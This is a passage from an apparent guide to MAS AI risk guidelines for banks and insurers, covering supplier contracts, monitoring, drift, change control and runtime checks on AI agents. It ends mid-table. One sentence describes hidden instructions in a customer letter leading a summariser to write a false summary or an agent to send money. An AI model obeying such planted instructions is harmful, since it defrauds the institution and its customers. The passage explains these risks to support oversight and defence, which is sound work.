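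The banks' list of risks includes overconfidence, where a model presents doubtful information so convincingly that users find it harder to apply their own judgement. This makes human review, one of the Association of Banks in Singapore's nine guardrails, less effective. The Association recommends training reviewers, giving them proper tools and recording what they do.

The bank can test its officers with planted errors, as in the training exercise for complaints staff. Suppose they check 200 documents at their normal pace, and 20 contain a planted serious error. If they find 12, they have caught 60%, although with so few errors their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. At 60%, 400 of the 1,000 errors would get through. They would probably catch a smaller share in real work, because people are more alert in a trial and the planted errors are ten times as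 common as real ones.

Despite these results, the bank may still have good reason to use the tool. If employees who copy the facts by hand make serious errors in 1.5% of documents, the bank already has 1,500 documents with such errors a year. The tool, even with imperfect review, would reduce that to about 400. The bank would be wrong, though, to assume that the review removes every error.

Better design can help officers catch more errors. In the draft Guidelines, MAS expected firms to design systems that are easier to oversee, according to Hogan Lovells. The loan tool could show each figure beside an image of the line it came from, so that an officer can compare the two in seconds. This helps officers catch wrong figures but may make omissions harder to notice. If the tool misses a second loan on page 60, it will show no figure for that loan, and an officer who checks only the lines shown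 won't see it.

To check for omissions, the bank could have officers read a random 5% of files from scratch, without seeing the tool's output, and then compare the results. The extra time this would take belongs in the cost calculation at the design stage. The comparison would give the bank a continuing measure of errors that both the tool and its usual reviewers miss.

### Independent review and the decision to launch

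Under Consideration 12, the firm tests for risks specific to AI and checks that the project has followed the agreed guardrails, controls and governance. A team can pass its accuracy test and still fail this review, for example if it promised to block hidden text but then switched the filter off because it slowed the tool down.

The independent reviewer should draw a new sample of documents. If they only reread the team's results, they will repeat any mistake the team made in choosing its sample.

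The Association of Banks in Singapore has since added guidance on this stage in a Companion Guide to its guardrails handbook, described on its *AI & Data Management* page. The guide covers common AI uses, their risks and ways to check whether the controls work. The Association presents it as a complement to the final Guidelines of October 2026, so a team starting now should use both together.

In the loan example, the project team reports no serious errors in 300 documents. The reviewer notices that only a few were phone photographs, so she tests 300 more photographs and finds nine serious errors. That is a rate of 3%, above the bank's limit of 1%. The committee could reject the tool, send it back for more work or approve it only for documents that arrive as digital files, with staff reading the photographs themselves.

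The third choice lets the bank use the tool where it works. But if self-employed applicants send more photographs than salaried ones, they will wait longer for a decision. The committee should ask for those waiting times before it approves the launch, and set a deadline for the team to either improve the tool's results on photographs or add enough staff to remove the delay.

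## Buying AI from outside suppliers

CNA reports that, under the final Guidelines, financial institutions are accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties developed, operated or provided. If a supplier's chatbot wrongly tells a policyholder that her travel insurance covers a cancelled flight, MAS will expect the insurer to explain.

Consideration 4 covers a firm's general arrangements with suppliers. Consideration 10 covers what Linklaters calls the "incremental AI-specific risks" of one product in one use case, meaning the risks that AI adds to those of an ordinary purchase. The firm has probably already checked the supplier's finances and cybersecurity and does not need to repeat that work. Fintech News Singapore's guide to the handbook's advice on suppliers similarly suggests looking for gaps in existing reviews before setting up a new AI function.

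The biggest gap usually involves changes to the product after purchase. Ordinary software mostly behaves the same way until the supplier releases a new version with notes on what changed. But an AI supplier can retrain or replace the underlying model without the customer noticing, so a test from January may be of little use in judging the product in July.

### AI that a supplier uses in its own work

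Suppose a bank hires an agency to collect overdue debts, and the agency uses a language model to write to borrowers. The bank did not choose the model and cannot see it. ASIFMA wanted MAS to exclude cases like this and cover only AI that a firm procures. It argued that firms should not have to meet life-cycle obligations for AI that runs entirely in a supplier's environment, and that suppliers should be accountable for what they control.

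ASIFMA is right that a bank cannot test a model it has no access to. But a borrower who receives a threatening letter from a collection agency owes the money to the bank and did not choose the agency. CNA's summary includes AI "operated" by third parties, which suggests that MAS kept the wider scope, though one sentence in a news report is weak evidence. A firm should check the final text, probably Section 5, to see what happened to the draft's paragraph 4.11 on third-party AI.

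The bank can still control the results. It can set rules for the letters, read a sample every month and end the contract if the agency ignores the rules. It can also make the agency pay for its mistakes, because being accountable to MAS does not stop a bank from recovering money from a supplier.

### What a firm can inspect

How much of an AI system a firm can check depends on how the firm obtains it. The table compares three common routes, using an insurer as an example.

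| | Model reached through a supplier's interface | Finished product containing AI | AI added by an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The insurer's developers build a chatbot that sends questions to a rented language model | The insurer subscribes to a complete chatbot | The insurer's email software gains a button that drafts replies |
| What the insurer can see | Its own instructions, every question and answer, and usually the model's version | The answers, some settings, and any records the supplier lets it export | The supplier's release notes and the drafts |
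| What it usually cannot see | The training data and how the model reaches an answer | The same, plus the supplier's instructions to the model and sometimes which model it is | Almost everything else, unless it asks |
| Best time to check | Before launch and before each change of version | Before signing the contract | Before anyone switches the feature on |

A case study in the Financial Stability Board's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes large international banks that similarly separate AI they customise, AI they use as supplied and AI embedded in a wider product. These banks put all three through the same life-cycle checks as their own AI, and add steps where they have too little visibility into the AI.

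AI that a supplier adds in an update is the easiest to miss, because the firm may have signed the contract years before the feature existed. The banks in the case study read suppliers' release notes to find new features that nobody has approved. ASIFMA asked MAS whether AI working in the background, such as a writing assistant, would count as newly "introduced" AI. A firm can avoid having to settle that question by rating the risk of any new feature that will handle customer data or affect what customers receive.

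A firm can also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training, and run it on its own computers. No supplier can then suddenly replace the model. The developer may still keep the training data private or restrict how others use the model. The firm also has to run and secure the model itself, which a small firm may find harder than managing a supplier.

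### Questions before signing

According to Fintech News Singapore, a financial institution first asks its suppliers which of their products contain AI, particularly when a contract is up for renewal. It then sends them a standard request for information. The handbook's appendix has a template for this request, the AI Card, which institutions can adapt.

The table applies the card's subjects to a travel insurer that wants to buy a chatbot for policyholders. The questions and answers are illustrations.

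| Subject on the card | Question for the supplier | Answer that needs a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | Which model does the chatbot use, and who makes it? | "A leading language model" |
| Intended use | Did you design it to explain what a policy covers? | "It can answer anything" |
| Technical limitations | Which questions and languages does it handle worst? | "No known limitations" |
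| Monitoring | Can we export every conversation and see when the model changed? | "We provide monthly usage totals" |
| Training data | What data did the developer use, and will you train on our customers' conversations? | "That is commercially sensitive" |

A completed card is only the supplier's own account, so the insurer should test some of its claims. If the supplier writes that the chatbot works equally well in English and Malay, the insurer can ask the chatbot the same 50 questions in both languages and compare the answers.

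To earn ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a supplier must pass an outside audit. The certificate gives the insurer some assurance about how the supplier manages AI, but the auditor will not have tested the chatbot on the insurer's policies. The FSB says that model cards, which describe how a developer built a model and what it can do, are generally not written for finance and may not explain how a firm can safely connect the model to its own systems.

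ASIFMA objected that firms would have to rate suppliers twice. MAS's outsourcing rules already require a firm to rate an arrangement by the damage its failure could do, and the draft added a separate rating for the AI. But the two ratings can differ. A payroll contract may be vital to a bank but contain only a trivial AI feature, while a cheap tool that flags suspicious insurance claims could lead staff to accuse honest customers of fraud. Putting both ratings on one form would remove much of the duplication.

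### Contract terms

The FSB suggests contract terms on monitoring, access and audit, continuity of service, data and termination. Fintech News Singapore adds terms requiring notice of new AI features, significant retraining and changes in how the supplier handles data. According to the law firm ZwillGen, US Treasury guidance also contemplates disclosure of the supplier's own suppliers, known as "fourth parties".

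For the insurer's chatbot, these subjects might become the following terms. The periods are invented.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Changes | 30 days' notice before the supplier replaces or retrains the model, changes its instructions or safety filters, or adds an AI feature |
| Use of data | No training on customers' conversations, processing only in named countries, and deletion within 30 days of the contract ending |
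| Audit | Access to all conversation records and a yearly report from an independent auditor |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of a data leak or serious fault, including one first found at another customer |
| Fourth parties | The name of the company that provides the model, and a promise to pass on its notices of change |
| Exit | The right to leave if a new model fails the insurer's tests, with records in a usable format and three months of continued service |

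The first row lists events because a promise to report "material changes" leaves the supplier to decide what is material. A supplier might shorten the chatbot's answers to save money and consider the change immaterial, even though the shorter answers no longer mention what a policy excludes.

Too many notices would also be a problem. ASIFMA wanted notice requirements to focus on general-purpose AI that firms buy directly, such as ChatGPT, rather than on every supplier that adds a minor feature. That would cut paperwork, but an insurer might never learn that its email software had gained an AI feature. An insurer with 80 software suppliers could ask the five whose AI affects customers for detailed notices, and the rest for a one-line alert when they add AI features.

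Exit terms are of little use unless the insurer has another way to provide the service. The FSB suggests an alternative supplier or the ability to provide the service manually. Suppose the chatbot receives 2,000 conversations a day and passes 12% to staff. Without it, employees would have to handle the other 1,760 too. At 60 a day each, the insurer would need about 30 more people by the next morning. A more realistic plan might be to put standard answers on the website and reserve the existing staff for customers who are stranded or ill.

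### A model replaced overnight

In a hypothetical case, a financial institution buys a chatbot from a supplier that rents the underlying language model from a larger company. The larger company then replaces the model with a newer version. The chatbot looks the same, but it now answers questions about policy exclusions that it used to pass to staff, and some of its answers are wrong.

Under the contract, the insurer should have received 30 days' warning, but this depended on the model company telling the chatbot's supplier and the supplier telling the insurer. If either failed to, the insurer has a contractual right to complain or leave, but that right will not have prevented Tuesday's mistakes.

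The inventory gives the insurer a second chance to notice that the model version has changed. The chatbot's entry records the version that the insurer tested and approved. If the supplier's service reports which version it is using, a simple program can compare the two every night and alert the chatbot's owner if they differ.

In its response to the FSB's consultation, the Cyber Risk Institute recommended that firms keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components and data sources behind each use of AI. Firms could then trace a faulty shared model more quickly. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns in its *AI Governance Framework* that a model's behaviour can also change when someone modifies its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The version number may stay the same when this happens, so it will not reveal every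 change.

Monitoring has to catch what the contract and inventory miss. Every morning the insurer puts the same 200 questions to the chatbot. The old model got four wrong, and the new one gets 14 wrong because it corrects two of the old mistakes but makes 12 new ones. If the two models were equally good, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about once in 80 times. That is enough reason to send questions about exclusions to staff until someone has investigated.

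The share of conversations passed to staff also falls, from 12% to 7%. With 2,000 conversations a day, a drop that large is far outside normal variation. A manager might welcome it because it saves staff time, so the alarm needs to go off for unusual falls as well as rises.

Reading a few conversations each week would be a poor substitute. If the true error rate rose from 2% to 7%, the chatbot would give about 100 more wrong answers every day, but a weekly random sample of 50 conversations would contain four or more errors slightly less than half the time.

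### When a supplier will not answer

A large insurer may be able to negotiate all this, but a financial adviser with eight employees, paying S$200 a month for a general-purpose chatbot, will usually have to accept the standard terms. Fintech News Singapore writes that most vendors will agree to a notice clause if asked. That is plausible for a small software company that wants the business, but doubtful for a model provider with millions of customers on the same contract.

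Suppliers' reluctance to describe their training data affects large firms too. According to Fintech News Singapore's account of the handbook, most organisations have no documented process for deciding whether to keep asking after a supplier refuses. The account suggests a one-page policy stating what information the firm requires, what it will accept instead and who approves a product when information is missing.

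The handbook offers three partial substitutes: an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses), the firm's own "compensatory testing" and a report from an outside expert. The FSB suggests two more, also partial: starting with low-risk uses and having people check the system more closely.

| Measure | What it helps with | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The cost of a claim, such as one for copyright infringement | Lost customers and reputation, and losses above the supplier's limit |
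| The firm's own tests | How the product behaves | What the supplier does with data, and how the product behaves after the next change |
| Outside expert's report | Whether the supplier has the controls it describes | Whether those controls suit this firm's use, and anything that changed after the audit |
| Low-risk uses only | How much harm an error can do | Employees who start using the product for something riskier |
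| Closer human checking | Errors that a person can notice | Errors that look right, and data leaks |

When a supplier withholds information, the substitute has to address what is missing. For example, testing a chatbot will not show an adviser where the supplier stores client data, but an auditor's report might. If the location remains unknown, the adviser can keep client details out of the chatbot and use it only for market summaries.

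A vendor's indemnity may cover only a small part of a loss. An opinion article in American Banker says that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. For the adviser's subscription, the cap would be S$2,400, even if a client lost S$50,000 because of a wrong answer. The article adds that US insurers can now use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A Singapore firm should check its own policy before relying on it to cover the rest.

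According to ASIFMA, the draft Guidelines included compensatory testing for when a supplier's disclosures were inadequate. ASIFMA asked MAS to define "inadequate". One workable definition is that disclosures are inadequate if the firm cannot justify its risk rating without the missing information. The FSB calls compensating controls "sub-optimal" and accepts that a firm may have to reject a product if these controls cannot bring the risk within the firm's appetite. Refusing to buy is also the only form of pressure on suppliers that every small firm can use.

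Small firms can get more information from suppliers by acting together. The FSB mentions pooled audits, in which several customers share one audit of a supplier, and suggests that firms, authorities and suppliers develop disclosure cards specifically for finance. If a trade association sent one AI Card on behalf of 200 advisers, a large provider would have more reason to fill it in and would only have to do so once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft worked on the toolkit, so they already know the template.

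### Dependence on the same few providers

An insurer with a sound contract, good tests and an exit plan may still be exposed because its competitors use the same provider. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that some global technology companies now offer both AI models and the infrastructure to train and run them. A bank that buys a chatbot from one company and a fraud tool from another may therefore depend on a single provider for both.

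A firm can reduce its own exposure by recording which AI providers it depends on, including those further down the supply chain, and asking them how they manage their own risks, as the FSB suggests in its 2026 report. A firm could ask, for example, how a provider has tested its ability to cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy.

These steps cannot remove the risk to the sector. Suppose that of 100 similar firms, 60 use provider A, 30 use B and 10 use C, and that B and C could each serve a quarter more customers than they do now. If A fails, B and C can take on only ten of its 60 customers between them. All 60 may have an exit plan to switch to B, and each firm's auditor may judge its plan sound because the auditor cannot see the other 59 plans.

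Lenders that use the same model can also make the same mistakes. If 15 lenders use one model to read payslips and it starts to misread a new layout, they may all turn down the same applicants, who then have few other lenders to try. A lender could avoid this by choosing a less popular model, but if that model is worse, the lender bears all the resulting losses, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the sector.

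Financial authorities are better placed to see the overall pattern, but the FSB found that their monitoring was still at an early stage. In early 2025 it surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities asked firms about their use of third-party AI, but only a few asked how critical it was or analysed public data on concentration in the AI supply chain. Definitions of AI also varied, which makes results from different countries hard to compare.

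The FSB judged at the time that financial firms made little use of generative AI for critical functions. By June 2026 it reported that overall AI adoption seemed to have accelerated since its 2024 study. It had also noted developments that could reduce concentration, including cheaper open-weight models, new providers and more competition in hardware.

In some countries, authorities directly oversee technology companies that they have designated as critical to the financial sector. MAS could also learn a good deal by combining the inventories that firms are now building, provided the entries list the underlying model as well as the company that sold the product. The FSB also suggests joint exercises with AI providers. An exercise in which all 60 customers of provider A tried to carry out their exit plans at the same time would show how many of them were relying on provider B.

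## Launching, monitoring, changing and retiring a system

A system that passes its tests can still fail later, because customers, staff and data change. Under Consideration 13, a firm therefore prepares monitoring and contingency plans before launch and chooses a launch method that suits the risk. It then monitors the system in use (Consideration 14) and records and reviews any changes to it (Consideration 15).

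Xinhua reports that, in the final Guidelines, MAS expects firms to manage AI risks across the whole life cycle. The details below come mainly from the draft and from MAS's 2024 review of banks, so firms should check them against Section 5 of the final text. The examples are illustrative, and most involve two systems at one bank: a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a personal loan, and the complaint summariser from earlier sections.

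### Choosing how to launch

If the bank switched every loan application to a new model at once, any fault would affect every applicant. The bank has several more cautious options.

| Form of launch | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | The old process makes the decisions while staff compare the new system's output | Staff do not yet rely on the new system, so the bank cannot see how they would use it |
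| Pilot | A few users work with the system for a set period | Rare errors may not appear, and volunteers may be more careful than other users |
| Phased launch | The system handles 5% of cases, then 25%, then all of them | Some harm, such as loan defaults, takes months to appear |
| Full launch | Everyone switches on the same day | Any fault reaches everyone, so this suits low-risk tools that are easy to switch off |

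Suppose the bank runs the new loan model alongside the old one for a month, and their results differ on 600 of 10,000 applications. Credit officers can study those 600 without affecting any customer. They will learn less about the applicants whom only the new model would have accepted, because these people get no loan and the bank can't see whether they would have repaid it.

A pilot shows how people use a system but is a poor way to find rare errors. If the complaint summariser makes a dangerous mistake in one letter out of 1,000, a pilot with 200 letters has an 82% chance of containing no such mistake. The bank also has to decide in advance what counts as a successful pilot. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, recommends explicit exit criteria for each stage. For the pilot, these could be an end date and a maximum number of serious omissions.

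ASIFMA wanted MAS to let firms deploy small pilots before finishing all their testing, and asked which controls a pilot needs at a minimum. Early deployment is reasonable for a tool that summarises internal memos, but a lending pilot affects real applicants, so the bank should first finish its testing through a parallel run.

*Statement 35*, part of an Australian government standard for public agencies, suggests phasing a launch by splitting cases between the old and new versions or by starting with some of the users. CDDO's *Reference Operating Model*, for the UK public sector, bases the form of launch on risk. The most critical systems go to a small group first, with a switch to turn them off.

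Before any of these launches, the bank needs to record the normal values of whatever it will monitor. For example, staff can tell in June that the share of self-employed applicants has doubled since January only if someone recorded the January share. Banks in the 2024 review usually set their alert thresholds during development and validation. Some also checked before launch that human oversight and backup models were in place and that users understood the system's limits.

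### Measures for predictive and generative systems

The bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, so it can compare the loan model's predictions with the results. But someone has to judge the quality of the complaint summariser's output. The DiMe Society, which works on digital medicine, makes a similar distinction in healthcare. It lists accuracy and drift for models that predict illness, and hallucinations, offensive output and patient ratings for chatbots.

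| What to watch | Loan model (predictive) | Complaint summariser (generative) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Types of applicant, missing fields | Length, language and subject of letters |
| Quality | Calibration: about 5% of borrowers with a predicted 5% risk should default | Omissions and invented facts in a monthly sample |
| Early signs | Sudden change in the approval rate | Blank or unusually short summaries |
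| Staff behaviour | How often officers overrule the model | How often staff correct a summary |
| Fairness | Approvals and defaults by group of applicants | Omissions by language of the letter |

Models that flag cases need two further measures, precision and recall. For a fraud model, precision is the share of flagged payments that are really fraud, and recall is the share of all frauds that the model flags. If the model flags 200 payments, of which 50 are fraudulent, and misses another 30 frauds, its precision is 25% and its recall is about 63%. The bank should track both, because staff can raise recall by having the model flag more payments, but this bothers more honest customers.

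ASIFMA asked MAS for examples of suitable monitoring metrics. According to *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, banks generally monitored the same measures they had used in development and validation, including stability, data quality and fairness. These are a sensible starting point because banks already have earlier results to compare with.

Loan defaults take months to appear. If the bank counts a borrower as in default after 90 days without a payment, it will see no defaults on January's loans until about May. IBM notes that when results are delayed like this, monitoring teams use proxy measures, such as changes in the model's inputs.

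### A worked example of drift

Drift is a change in the data a model receives, or in how that data relates to what the model predicts. A common measure of drift in the data is the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, the bank divides applicants into groups and compares each group's share now with its share when the bank built the model:

PSI = sum over groups of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

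Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. In this example, the bank has begun advertising loans to drivers and couriers who find work through apps.

| Applicants | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.6) = 0.102 |
| Self-employed | 30% | 30% | 0 × ln(1) = 0 |
| App-based workers | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.139 |
| Total | | | 0.241 |

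A fall in a group's share also adds a positive number to the PSI, so changes in different groups can't cancel each other out. As a rule of thumb, credit modellers treat a PSI below 0.1 as a minor change and 0.25 as the alarm level. A bank that acted only at 0.25 would do nothing here, although the share of app-based workers has doubled. A bank with a warning level of 0.1 would look into the change.

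The index has several blind spots:

- It does not measure whether predictions are still right. If a recession doubles defaults among the same mix of applicants, the PSI stays at zero. It can also be high while the model works well, if the model predicts repayment accurately for app-based workers.
- It gives no direction. A move from 30/30/40% back to 50/30/20% also produces 0.24.
- It depends on the groups. Suppose the bank splits the self-employed into shop owners and freelancers, each with an expected share of 15%, and their actual shares are 10% and 20%. The PSI rises to about 0.28, which sets off the alarm.
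- It ignores changes inside a group. Salaried applicants' incomes could fall by a tenth without altering their share.
- It takes no account of numbers. At a branch with 20 applications a month, the shift in the table amounts to four people.

The bank should then find the cause. If advertising brought in the new applicants, analysts can check how well the model predicted repayment on earlier loans to app-based workers. If a faulty online form has put salaried people in the wrong group, the bank should repair the form before any retraining, because the model would otherwise learn from the wrong labels.

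### Who receives an alert and what happens next

An alert should go to someone who can act on it, or to a deputy when that person is on holiday. This table lists possible responses for the loan model.

| What happens | Who receives the alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Income is missing from 20% of applications, instead of the usual 1% | Technology staff on duty and the model's owner | Pause the model and have officers assess applications by hand |
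| The approval rate falls from 60% to 45% on the day of an update | Technology staff on duty and the owner | Return to the earlier version and reassess that day's refusals |
| The PSI passes 0.25 | Owner and developers | Find the cause within a week while the model keeps running |
| Defaults exceed the bank's limit | Owner and chief risk officer | Pause the model, then decide whether to retrain, rebuild or retire it |

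Returning to an earlier version helps only if the update caused the fault. If the economy has changed, the older model may do even worse because it learned from older data. *Statement 36*, from the same Australian standard, calls for an automatic return to the last stable version after critical failures the agency defined in advance, and leaves people to handle other failures.

Too many alerts can be as harmful as too few. If a bank checks ten measures on each of 100 systems every week, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will receive about ten false alarms a week and may start ignoring alerts. The bank can reduce false alarms by watching fewer measures on low-risk systems. Most banks in MAS's review tracked each problem from discovery to resolution.

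AI systems need periodic independent review as well as routine alerts. ASIFMA asked MAS to confirm that independent reviewers could rely on performance results, perhaps without repeating the full validation, and that these reviewers could include internal teams separate from those running the AI. An internal team can review a system well if its managers do not depend on the system's success. But a bank cannot tell from performance results that it has chosen the wrong measure, so someone should occasionally question the measures too.

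### Fallbacks and kill switches

In the draft Guidelines, MAS expected financial institutions to have contingency plans for high-risk AI, according to Baker McKenzie. The banks MAS had reviewed generally had such plans, with other systems or manual work as fallbacks, and tested them regularly.

A manual fallback needs enough people, as with the insurer's chatbot. Suppose the loan model handles 400 applications a day, and the bank has ten officers who can each assess 15. Without the model, 250 applicants a day would have to wait, so the bank should decide in advance whose applications come first. Officers who have not assessed a loan by hand for two years may manage fewer than 15, which the bank can check by switching the model off for a practice day. A backup model would be faster, but if it takes incomes from the same faulty database, both models will fail.

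A few of the banks had kill switches for mission-critical AI, such as trading systems. These switches deactivate a system that exceeds risk tolerances. ASIFMA warned that a kill switch may not be feasible in some designs, and asked when MAS would accept narrower controls, such as limiting the number of actions, sending cases elsewhere or disabling one feature.

Whether to restrict a system or stop it completely can depend on how well staff understand the fault. If a bank's loan model misjudges only app-based workers, the bank can send their applications to officers and keep using the model for other applicants. If nobody knows why the approval rate has collapsed, stopping the model completely is safer.

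### Which changes need a new review

Most banks in the 2024 review required their control functions, such as risk and compliance, to approve material changes in advance. These banks treated a fundamental change to a model's design or training method as material, while retraining on newer data might need only a performance check. A bank should define "material" before anyone proposes a change, because a team with a deadline will otherwise be tempted to classify its own changes as minor.

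| Change | Minimum check | When to repeat the independent review |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | Compare the new and current versions on the same recent cases | The developers also change the model's design, training method or inputs |
| New prompt | Rerun the whole test set, because an instruction to write shorter summaries could cause omissions | The prompt adds a task, such as proposing compensation |
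| New data source | Check permission and quality, then test the system with the new data | The data affects decisions in a high-risk system |
| New group of users or customers | Reassess the risk rating and test cases from the new group | The group differs greatly from those in the original tests, or errors would harm it more |

Small changes can add up. If the bank lets each new prompt lower accuracy by up to half a percentage point, ten new prompts could lower it by five points without failing any checks. Staff should therefore compare each version with the one the independent reviewer last approved, as well as with the version it replaces.

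Fraud models need frequent updates because criminals change their methods to avoid detection. Some banks let these models update automatically, and call them "dynamic AI". These banks had to justify the automatic updates, and they limited what could change. For example, a model might retrain on newer data but not change its own design. They also added data checks and set stricter alarm levels. Banks could also keep the current version in use until the new one has matched it on a set of known frauds.

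The bank should record suppliers' updates alongside its own changes, so that staff investigating a fault can see everything that changed that week.

Version control keeps each version of a system and a record of what changed, which lets a bank restore an earlier version. The banks kept versions of data, settings and trained models as well as code. A bank that restored last month's loan model without the old data-processing code, for example, might feed it incomes in the wrong format.

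### Retiring a system

Under the draft, a firm would retire AI that it no longer needed or that exceeded its risk tolerance. The US standards agency NIST also includes procedures in its AI risk framework for phasing out systems without increasing risk.

Switching off a system can disrupt other work that depends on it. Suppose the collections department uses the loan model's scores to decide which borrowers to call first. If the bank replaces the model without telling that department, its staff may work from old scores for months. The owner should check the inventory for dependent systems and agree on a replacement with each affected department before the switch-off date.

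The bank then removes the model's access to customer data, ends any supplier contract and deletes data it no longer needs. It marks the inventory entry as retired but keeps it, because borrowers may still be repaying five-year loans that the model approved, and the bank may have to explain those decisions. A month later, technology staff can check the network logs for any program still trying to use the model.

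### Records that let an auditor reconstruct a decision

Suppose the bank refuses a loan on 3 March, and in September the applicant asks why. To reconstruct the decision, an auditor would need:

- the applicant's data exactly as the model received it, because the customer database may have changed since March
- the version of the model and its settings on that day
- the model's score and the cut-off for approval
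- the officer's name, what the officer saw, and the reason for following or overruling the model
- any alert that was open at the time

For the complaint summariser, the bank would also keep the prompt, the original letter and the summary. These records contain personal data, so the bank should restrict access to them and set a deletion date.

The development records described earlier are instead meant to let someone else repeat the work. At the banks in MAS's review, they commonly included the random seeds used in training. ASIFMA called it unrealistic to expect firms to reproduce a model's results, particularly for models that update continuously, and wanted MAS to focus on whether an auditor could follow the method. That objection has some force for a rented language model, which may summarise the same letter differently each time. It does not excuse missing records of individual decisions,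 because an auditor can read a saved summary without having to generate it again.

### Tracing one live system

An auditor can test much of this work in an afternoon by tracing one live system from its inventory entry to its latest alert. The auditor should choose the system, because an owner would probably pick one with well-kept records.

1. Compare the version in the inventory with the version in use.
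2. Find the approval for that version and check that the team met any conditions.
3. Recalculate one recent monitoring figure from the original data.
4. Find the latest alert, and check who received it, how quickly they acted and what they decided.
5. Reconstruct one customer's case from that day.

If the system has never produced an alert, staff can feed the monitoring software test data that should trigger one. They may find, for example, that the alert goes to a manager who has left. Tracing one system completely does not prove that the others are sound, so the auditor should trace a different system each quarter.

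For the loan model, the trace might show that the PSI was 0.24 in June and triggered no alert. The auditor should ask who looked at that figure and whether they noticed that the share of app-based workers had doubled.

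## Setting limits for AI agents

Monitoring may take days or weeks to reveal that a loan model is going wrong, and the bank can then pause the model. An agent can do a lot of harm in much less time. If it sends 20 payments a minute and an alarm goes off after 15 minutes, 300 payments have already left the bank.

The Guidelines cover agents along with all other AI. More autonomous systems get a higher reliance score in a firm's risk rating. A firm still has to decide which actions each agent may take. In July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published a proposal for checking every action before an agent carries it out.

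### Why agents strain the usual controls

Most AI controls suit systems that produce an answer for someone to read. But if an agent refunds the wrong customer, the money has already gone and the bank has to ask for it back.

Agents also work through many steps, and small error rates add up. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to finish a job and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will complete only about 90% of jobs without a mistake. A team that tested each step separately would see 99% accuracy and might not notice that about one job in ten contains a mistake, so it should also test whole jobs.

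An agent needs access to other systems to do its work. A summariser needs only the letter it is summarising, but an agent that handles complaints may need the customer's account, the email system and the power to issue refunds. An attacker who hides instructions in a letter could make the summariser write a false summary, or make the agent send someone money.

One agent's mistake can become another agent's input. If one agent records a client's former job as "teacher" instead of "trader", a second may flag the client's wealth as implausible, and a third may draft a report of suspected money laundering. Testing the second and third agents separately would not reveal the problem, because both handle the information they receive correctly.

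### What the handbook leaves open

The March toolkit covers agentic AI, but none of its 17 Considerations deals only with agents. A firm applies the general ones to its agents, from keeping an inventory to monitoring after launch. For example, listing each agent's access rights in the inventory would help the firm find every agent that can issue refunds.

The July white paper identifies a gap in the oversight of AI agents, according to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), an article on the blog of a company that sells software for monitoring traffic between programs. Risk teams check a model before deployment and auditors check the results later, but nobody checks an agent's action just before it happens.

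Boksic describes two other gaps from the paper. When an agent needs a person's help, it typically sends an email or raises a flag on a dashboard, with no deadline for an answer and no record for auditors. Institutions have also built separate guardrails that do not work with one another.

### The workgroup and BuildFin.ai

When MAS released the toolkit, it left further work on agents to a new AI risk management workgroup. According to the release carried by Mondo Visione, the workgroup is to develop resources to help firms implement the toolkit, help them share knowledge, and build capabilities and frameworks for newer technologies such as agentic AI. Its members come from the MindForge consortium and other parts of the industry.

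The workgroup is part of BuildFin.ai, whose members pool expertise and data to produce resources for the whole sector. These resources could help a small insurer without its own specialists work out how to control an agent.

The workgroup does not appear to have published anything under its own name by early December 2026. The July white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), covers a subject that MAS had assigned to the workgroup, but MAS credits the paper to financial institutions and fintech companies working under BuildFin.ai. In its announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), MAS invites others to join "the BuildFin.ai work group" and help with later versions, and does not mention the AI risk management workgroup.

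The list of contributors does not settle the matter. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists eight companies: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. Only HSBC, Manulife and OCBC had belonged to the MindForge consortium, but the workgroup is open to outsiders. SAFR is therefore best described as a BuildFin.ai project that builds on the toolkit, possibly involving some of the same people.

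### The status of SAFR

SAFR is voluntary. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it does not indicate what future guidance will contain. The law firm calls it an MAS "information paper", but MAS calls it an industry white paper. PYMNTS overstates its status by writing that MAS "is asking banks" to carry out the checks.

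A firm can therefore control its agents another way, as long as it meets the Guidelines. In August 2026, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong answered a question about whether SAFR could become mandatory. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS made no commitment and gave no timetable, but said it would keep developing good practices with the industry while reviewing its supervisory expectations.

### How SAFR checks an action

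"Runtime" means the period when software is running. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision to do something and the system that would carry it out. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components, which all use a structured record called the governance envelope. A proposed payment would go through them as follows:

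1. The agent proposes the payment. The envelope records what it wants to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision.
2. The identity component checks that the proposal comes from an agent in the firm's register. No other check begins until this one is complete.
3. The controls repository supplies the relevant rules, which may come from the firm's policies, regulations, product terms or the customer's instructions.
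4. The disposition engine compares the proposal with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
5. The audit log records the decision. Staff can add entries but cannot alter old ones without leaving a trace.

The table shows the four outcomes, with invented examples from an agent that pays a company's bills.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
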